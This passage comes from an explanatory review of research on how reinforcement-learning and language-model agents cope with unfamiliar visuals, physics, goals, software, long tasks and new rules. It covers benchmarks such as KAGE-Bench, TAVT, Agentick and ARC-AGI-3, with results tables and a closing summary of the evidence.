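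Some evidence suggests that pretraining isn't enough. The foundation reports that models with pretraining alone still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, while models that reason at length before answering had made rapid progress. Developers train this reasoning largely by reinforcement learning, which probably explains part of the progress. But reasoning at length also uses far more computation on each puzzle, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the extra computation.

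Reinforcement learning without pretraining has done much worse on these games. StochasticGoose learned which actions had an effect and relied on search for the rest, and no comparable system has scored close to the best language models. The new results show that a pretrained language model can learn an unfamiliar puzzle game in fewer moves than most people. They don't overturn the findings on Atari agents, which started from random weights and failed when their games changed.

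## Which kinds of change still defeat reinforcement-learned agents?

Agents trained from scratch still fail when only the colours of a game change, and in June 2026 the best language-model agent completed fewer than one in five tasks in unfamiliar professional software. The newest language models do well in unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games, but that doesn't show how agents cope with other kinds of change.

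### New colours, lighting and backgrounds

In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built a platform game in which they could change one visual feature at a time. The character runs to the right and jumps over gaps and obstacles. The controls, physics and rewards stay the same, so any fall in success must come from how the agent responds to the picture. They trained PPO agents on one version of the game for 25 million steps and tested them on another, using 34 pairs of versions and ten training runs for each pair.

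| What changed | Success on the training version | Success on the altered version | Distance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters over the whole picture, such as hue or brightness | 83% | 11% | 12% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% | 21% |
| Colour of the terrain | 86% | 32% | 4% |
| Background | 90% | 42% | 30% |
| Extra characters or shapes | 81% | 56% | 4% |
| The agent's own appearance | 76% | 60% | 2% |

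Filters and lighting did the most harm. The ranking depends partly on which changes the researchers chose and how strong they made them, and the terrain row comes from a single pair. Results also vary widely within a row. Adding 27 kinds of character to the scene made no difference to agents drawn as a skeleton, but adding seven shapes identical to the agent cut success from 75% to 6%. These agents saw one frame at a time and had no memory, so they couldn't work out which shape they controlled by watching which one moved, as a person could after pressing a key.

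Agents often kept running but still failed. When the researchers removed all colour from the picture, the average distance fell only from 499 to 436, but success fell from 100% to 2%. Success requires a distance of 490 within 500 steps, and a nearly perfect run covers about 500, so an agent that loses more than about ten steps by hesitating at several obstacles will fail. This standard is strict, but the agents also clearly played worse, and their return fell by 593 points. Under the game's default rewards, the missing distance accounts for only about 13 of those points, so most of the loss must come from penalties for standing still and for unnecessary jumps.

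A policy that always presses right and jump, whatever is on the screen, reaches the end 59% of the time. Its return is very low because it loses points for each jump, but it succeeds far more often than the trained agents did with a filter over the picture.

Agents coped much better with new backgrounds when their training backgrounds were more varied. Those trained on a black background succeeded in 90% of attempts there, but only about 1% on purple, lime and indigo backgrounds. Those trained on red, green and blue backgrounds succeeded in 80% of attempts on those colours and 65% on the same new ones. Training on a single detailed picture also helped, perhaps because one picture already contains many colours and textures. Success fell only from 94% to 85% on a different picture, and with three training pictures there was no drop. The benchmark has no matching comparisons for filters or lighting,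 so it doesn't show whether variety would help as much there.

Altering the training images was less effective. Covering random patches with blocks of colour improved success on seven of the eight hardest changes, but often only slightly. With the hue reversed, for example, success rose from 1% to 3%. But with the new terrain colour, success fell from 32% to 4%. Randomly cropping and resizing the picture prevented the agents from learning even the original game. Cherepanov and colleagues suspect this is because a player needs to know exactly where things are on the screen to time a jump.

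These results probably overstate how well the agents generalise. For each run, the researchers recorded the best score on the altered version at any point in training. A developer without access to that version couldn't tell which point to choose. But the researchers tested only one main type of agent in one game. They also have no human scores, and people might struggle with a few of the changes, such as heavy noise. By replacing familiar objects with plain blocks, Dubey and colleagues found that people do depend on appearance when they learn a new game, although their players eventually finished.

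### Physics and goals outside the training range

An agent that sees the scene correctly can still fail when the physics changes, because it may have to move differently. Packer and colleagues tested such changes in 2018 by varying quantities such as mass, friction and motor power in six control tasks. PPO agents succeeded in 78% of attempts when training and testing used the same fixed settings, and in 71% when both used the same range of settings. Their combined score on tests outside the training settings was 48%. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the success rates were 86% with fixed settings and 40% with a range, and the combined score outside the training settings was 10%.

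Some extreme settings are harder in themselves, such as balancing a long, light pole, so the fall from 71% to 48% is not entirely due to poor transfer. Concentrating training on the tenth of settings where PPO did worst raised its score outside the training settings to 59%, but the method failed almost completely with another algorithm, A2C.

Adding the meta-RL method RL² to A2C lowered its score outside the training settings from 64% to 34%. But the combination succeeded in only 46% of attempts even when nothing changed, so it had not learned the tasks well enough for a fair test of its ability to adapt.

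Later meta-RL agents give a better test because they master the tasks they train on. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared nine methods on two simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching a point and pushing an object to a point. In one version, the agents trained and were scored on goals throughout the area. In another, they trained only on goals in an inner region and were tested on goals outside it. The table shows success rates for six of the methods, with the new method, TAVT, in the last row.

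| Method | Reach, trained on whole area | Reach, outside the trained region | Push, trained on whole area | Push, outside the trained region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 97% | 48% | 94% | 55% |
| RL² | 95% | 73% | 98% | 38% |
| VariBAD | 73% | 82% | 88% | 65% |
| PEARL | 48% | 48% | 61% | 55% |
| AMAGO | 71% | 43% | 87% | 83% |
| TAVT | 98% | 99% | 98% | 92% |

MAML and RL² reached nearly every goal when they had trained on the whole area, so the outer goals can't be much harder than the others. Yet these two methods lost the most in pushing when the outer goals were new. MAML's inner loop is an ordinary learning algorithm, which should in principle keep working on unfamiliar tasks, but a few updates were evidently not enough.

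TAVT avoids most of the loss by inventing extra tasks during training. Like PEARL, it describes each task with a set of hidden numbers. It trains these so that the distance between two tasks' numbers matches how much their rewards and transitions differ. It then mixes the numbers of real tasks to describe virtual ones, with weights that add up to 1 but can be negative. Suppose that two training tasks require running at speeds of 1 and 3, and that the hidden numbers line up with speed. Equal weights give a virtual task with a speed of 2, while weights of −0.25 and 1.25 give

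−0.25 × 1 + 1.25 × 3 = 3.5,

which is faster than either. A second network predicts the rewards and next states for the virtual task, and the policy trains on these predictions along with its real experience.

The method was less reliable at generating new physics. Errors in the predicted next states made the agent overestimate its return, so Kim and colleagues got the best results by mixing predicted and real states in a ratio of one to nine. Most of their other tests also used tasks in a gap between two trained ranges. For example, agents trained on target speeds below 0.5 and above 3 had to run at speeds in between, which is easier to prepare for than a speed beyond both ranges.

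TAVT depends on tasks varying along a quantity that the agent can extend, such as speed or position. Mixing tasks in which only arms A and B of a slot machine pay can't produce a task in which arm C pays. The comparison may also favour TAVT, because its developers ran the other methods themselves with default settings. Even so, the comparison shows that an agent can go somewhat beyond its training range without its performance collapsing.

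AgentRobustBench found that changes to transitions and rewards also cause problems for language-model agents. But the models' training data is mostly secret, so we can't say how far those changes were outside their training range.

### What theory can promise

Mathematical bounds can limit how much return an agent loses when test tasks differ from training tasks. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derives one for agents that receive between 0 and 1 points per step. It has the form

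training return − test return ≤ √(2D) / (1 − γ) + two other terms.

D measures how different the training and test distributions are, and is 0 when they are the same. γ is the discount. Of the other two terms, one depends on how closely the meta-learned weights fit the particular training tasks, and it can shrink as the number of tasks grows. The other depends on how closely the adapted policies fit their own tasks.

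The term containing D doesn't depend on the number of training tasks, so drawing a million more from the same distribution leaves it unchanged. A developer can reduce it only by bringing the training distribution closer to the test distribution. This matches what happened in CoinRun, where training on 100,000 levels with the coin in the same place didn't prepare agents for a coin elsewhere.

An example shows how cautious the bound is. Suppose that all training tasks are of one kind, and that this kind makes up 90% of the test. Then D = ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 10, and the first term allows a loss of

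√(2 × 0.105) / 0.1 ≈ 4.6.

Yet an agent that does perfectly on the familiar 90% and gets nothing on the rest loses only 1 point on average. Once D reaches 0.5, the first term allows a loss of 10, so the bound guarantees nothing. D can even be infinite if training includes something that never happens in the test. A large D therefore removes the guarantee, but the agent may still do well, as TAVT did.

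Liu also shows that D can grow with the length of an attempt, because a difference in the transitions or rewards can count at every step, while a difference in the starting state counts only once. A separate bound applies when an agent trains on a broad set of tasks and is tested on a narrow part of it. This bound can get worse as developers add tasks that have little to do with that part, which weakens the mathematical guarantee but doesn't show that the extra tasks would harm a real agent.

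### Unfamiliar software and interfaces

A network trained from scratch usually has one output for each action in its game, so it can't output an action that the game lacked. Language-model agents can write any command or click anywhere on a screen, so researchers can test them in software they have seldom or never used.

*Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on five professional web applications that other benchmarks seldom cover: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. Each has 20 tasks that depend heavily on vision. The best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks, while non-experts completed more than 80%.

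The researchers chose the tasks to test three abilities they thought other benchmarks neglected: following events over time, understanding graphics and reasoning in three dimensions. An agent that was bad at these would fail even in an application it knew well, so unfamiliar software was not the only difficulty. The result also dates from before the sharp rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, and newer models may do much better. It does show that the tasks were reasonable to ask of someone without special training.

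*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) compares different types of agent on the same 37 grid-world tasks. A program generates the layouts at four levels of difficulty, and each state is available in five formats, including a picture, a grid of text characters and a description in words. The score is calculated like the human-normalised score, except that a program written to solve the task replaces the human player. The generalisation column below covers three tasks: inferring a rule from demonstrations, crossing a maze that changes in phases, and coping with unreliable observations.

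| Agent | Training on these tasks | Overall score | Generalisation tasks | Success, easy | Success, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | imitated 250,000 correct moves | 0.447 | 0.350 | 65% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini | none | 0.309 | 0.437 | 49% | 19% |
| PPO, from scratch | 2 million steps per task and level | 0.287 | 0.163 | 61% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | none | 0.228 | 0.327 | 45% | 10% |

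The PPO agents never had to transfer from one task to another, so this table doesn't show that GPT-5 mini transfers better than PPO. Berseth trained 148 separate PPO agents, one for each task at each level, and tested them only on new layouts. The language models were also told the objective in words, while PPO had to learn it from rewards.

The language models were also handicapped, because they saw only the current state, with no record of earlier moves, and could write at most 100 tokens (short pieces of text) before choosing an action. GPT-5 mini therefore couldn't learn from its mistakes during an attempt, so its lead on the generalisation tasks must come from what it had learned beforehand. The fine-tuned model improved most overall, but it learned by imitation, so its result is not evidence about reinforcement learning. The study did not include people or the companies' strongest models.

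Agentick isolates the effect of the observation's form. On the same task, the untrained Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.228 when it received the state as a grid of characters and 0.181 when it received a description in words. Asking the model to reason briefly before each move had a much larger effect, raising its score on the grid from 0.023 to 0.228.

Pretraining clearly helps agents get started in new software. It is less certain that reinforcement learning in other environments helps further, since the 2026 transfer studies found small average gains in one case and losses in the other.

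### Longer tasks and rules that change midway

An agent that works for longer has more chances to make mistakes and more to remember. If the rules change partway through, it also has to detect which of its earlier conclusions no longer hold. Tests often combine these difficulties, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters.

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) gave five language models a grid game in which the player collects three key fragments and leaves through a door. The player sees only the nearby cells, and sometimes sees them incorrectly. Conditions such as the reliability of movement can change every 25 steps, the game can move the player elsewhere every 50 steps, and the player's abilities get worse after 100 steps. Each model played 50 games on each grid size.

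| Model | 6 × 6 grid | 8 × 8 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B, without extended reasoning | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Every model won less often on the largest grid than on the smallest. The average win rate, excluding Qwen3, fell from 45% to about 32%. With 50 games in each cell, a win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the rises between the second and third columns could easily be due to chance.

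The table doesn't show how much harm the rule changes did, because larger grids both made the game longer and exposed the models to more changes. GPT-5.2's wins took an average of 35 steps on the smallest grid and 85 on the largest. A typical win on the smallest grid was over before the player was moved or its abilities got worse, while a typical win on the largest included three changes in conditions. A log recorded when each change happened, so the models only had to work out what was different.

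Luck also affected the results. The game normally places two of the three key fragments on the grid, and the player has to find the third by experimenting, for example with tiles whose effects are hidden. Even under the right conditions, such a tile yields a fragment only half the time. A perfect player might therefore lose some games, and without human scores it is hard to judge how good 50% is.

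AutumnBench tests more directly whether a player notices a rule change, but its comparison with people is out of date. EBR-bench covers another kind of long task, in which models failed to improve over repeated games.

The evidence about agents trained from scratch is mostly indirect. ACCEL's agents could handle much larger mazes by continuing to follow the wall, while AdA needed training on longer sessions to keep improving for longer.

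### New combinations and new rules

An agent that knows two rules separately may not be able to use them together. It may know how to carry a key and how to push a box, but never have had to push a box aside to reach a key. Ideally, researchers would train an agent on each rule alone and on some combinations, then test it on the remaining combinations at the same level of difficulty.

Existing results only approximate a test of whether agents can handle new combinations of familiar elements. ACCEL's walker did badly when all three familiar obstacles were extreme, but those levels were also harder, so the combination may not explain the failure. The best language models can handle the combined rules in ARC-AGI-3's later levels, but nobody outside the companies that built them knows which combinations they were trained on.

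Other tests make the whole procedure unfamiliar. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles like those in an escape room. The agent has to work out a new sequence of tool calls and revise it when it fails. Because early steps can matter much later, the puzzles test memory and planning as well as the ability to combine tools in new ways.

Agents trained only with reinforcement learning differ most clearly from those that also have pretraining when the rules are entirely new. Varied training didn't prepare ACCEL's walker for stairs, and meta-RL didn't prepare AdA to move an object with a tool. The best pretrained language models work out the rules of most new puzzle games as they play.

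### The evidence by kind of change

An empty cell in the table below means that none of these studies measured the effect. The figures come from different tests, so those in the same row can be compared only if their cells name the same test.

| Kind of change | Agents trained from scratch | Language-model agents | People | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Success fell from 83% to 11% under filters; varied backgrounds removed most of the loss on new ones (Cherepanov and colleagues) | | Slower to learn a game when its pictures hid what objects were | Strong for PPO in one game |
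| Physics outside the training range | PPO fell from 71% to 48% (Packer and colleagues) | Among the most damaging changes in AgentRobustBench | Mostly kept or raised their scores in altered Atari games, after reading what had changed | Moderate; some settings were also harder |
| Goals outside the training range | In pushing, RL² reached 38% and TAVT 92% (Kim and colleagues) | LaMer solved 50% and 81% of two unpractised kinds of household task | | Moderate for simple robot tasks, weak for language models |
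| Interface or software | | Best agent completed 19.1% (Vysotskyi and colleagues) | Over 80% on the same tasks | Large gap, but the tasks also tested difficult visual skills |
| Longer tasks | ACCEL solved 53% of much larger mazes | Four models fell from 45% to 32% on average as the grid grew (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka) | | Weak; length changed together with other things |
| New combinations of known rules | ACCEL solved 12% of levels with three extreme obstacles | Up to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which includes such combinations | At least two in ten testers finished each ARC-AGI-3 game | Weak; no test isolates the combination |
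| Rules that change during a task | | Behind people on AutumnBench in October 2025 | Ahead of the models on AutumnBench | Weak and out of date |
| Rules never met in training | ACCEL solved 12% of levels with stairs; AdA failed with an unfamiliar use of tools | Up to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 | Solved the task that AdA failed; average tester scored an estimated 48% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games | Strong for turn-based puzzle games, weak elsewhere |
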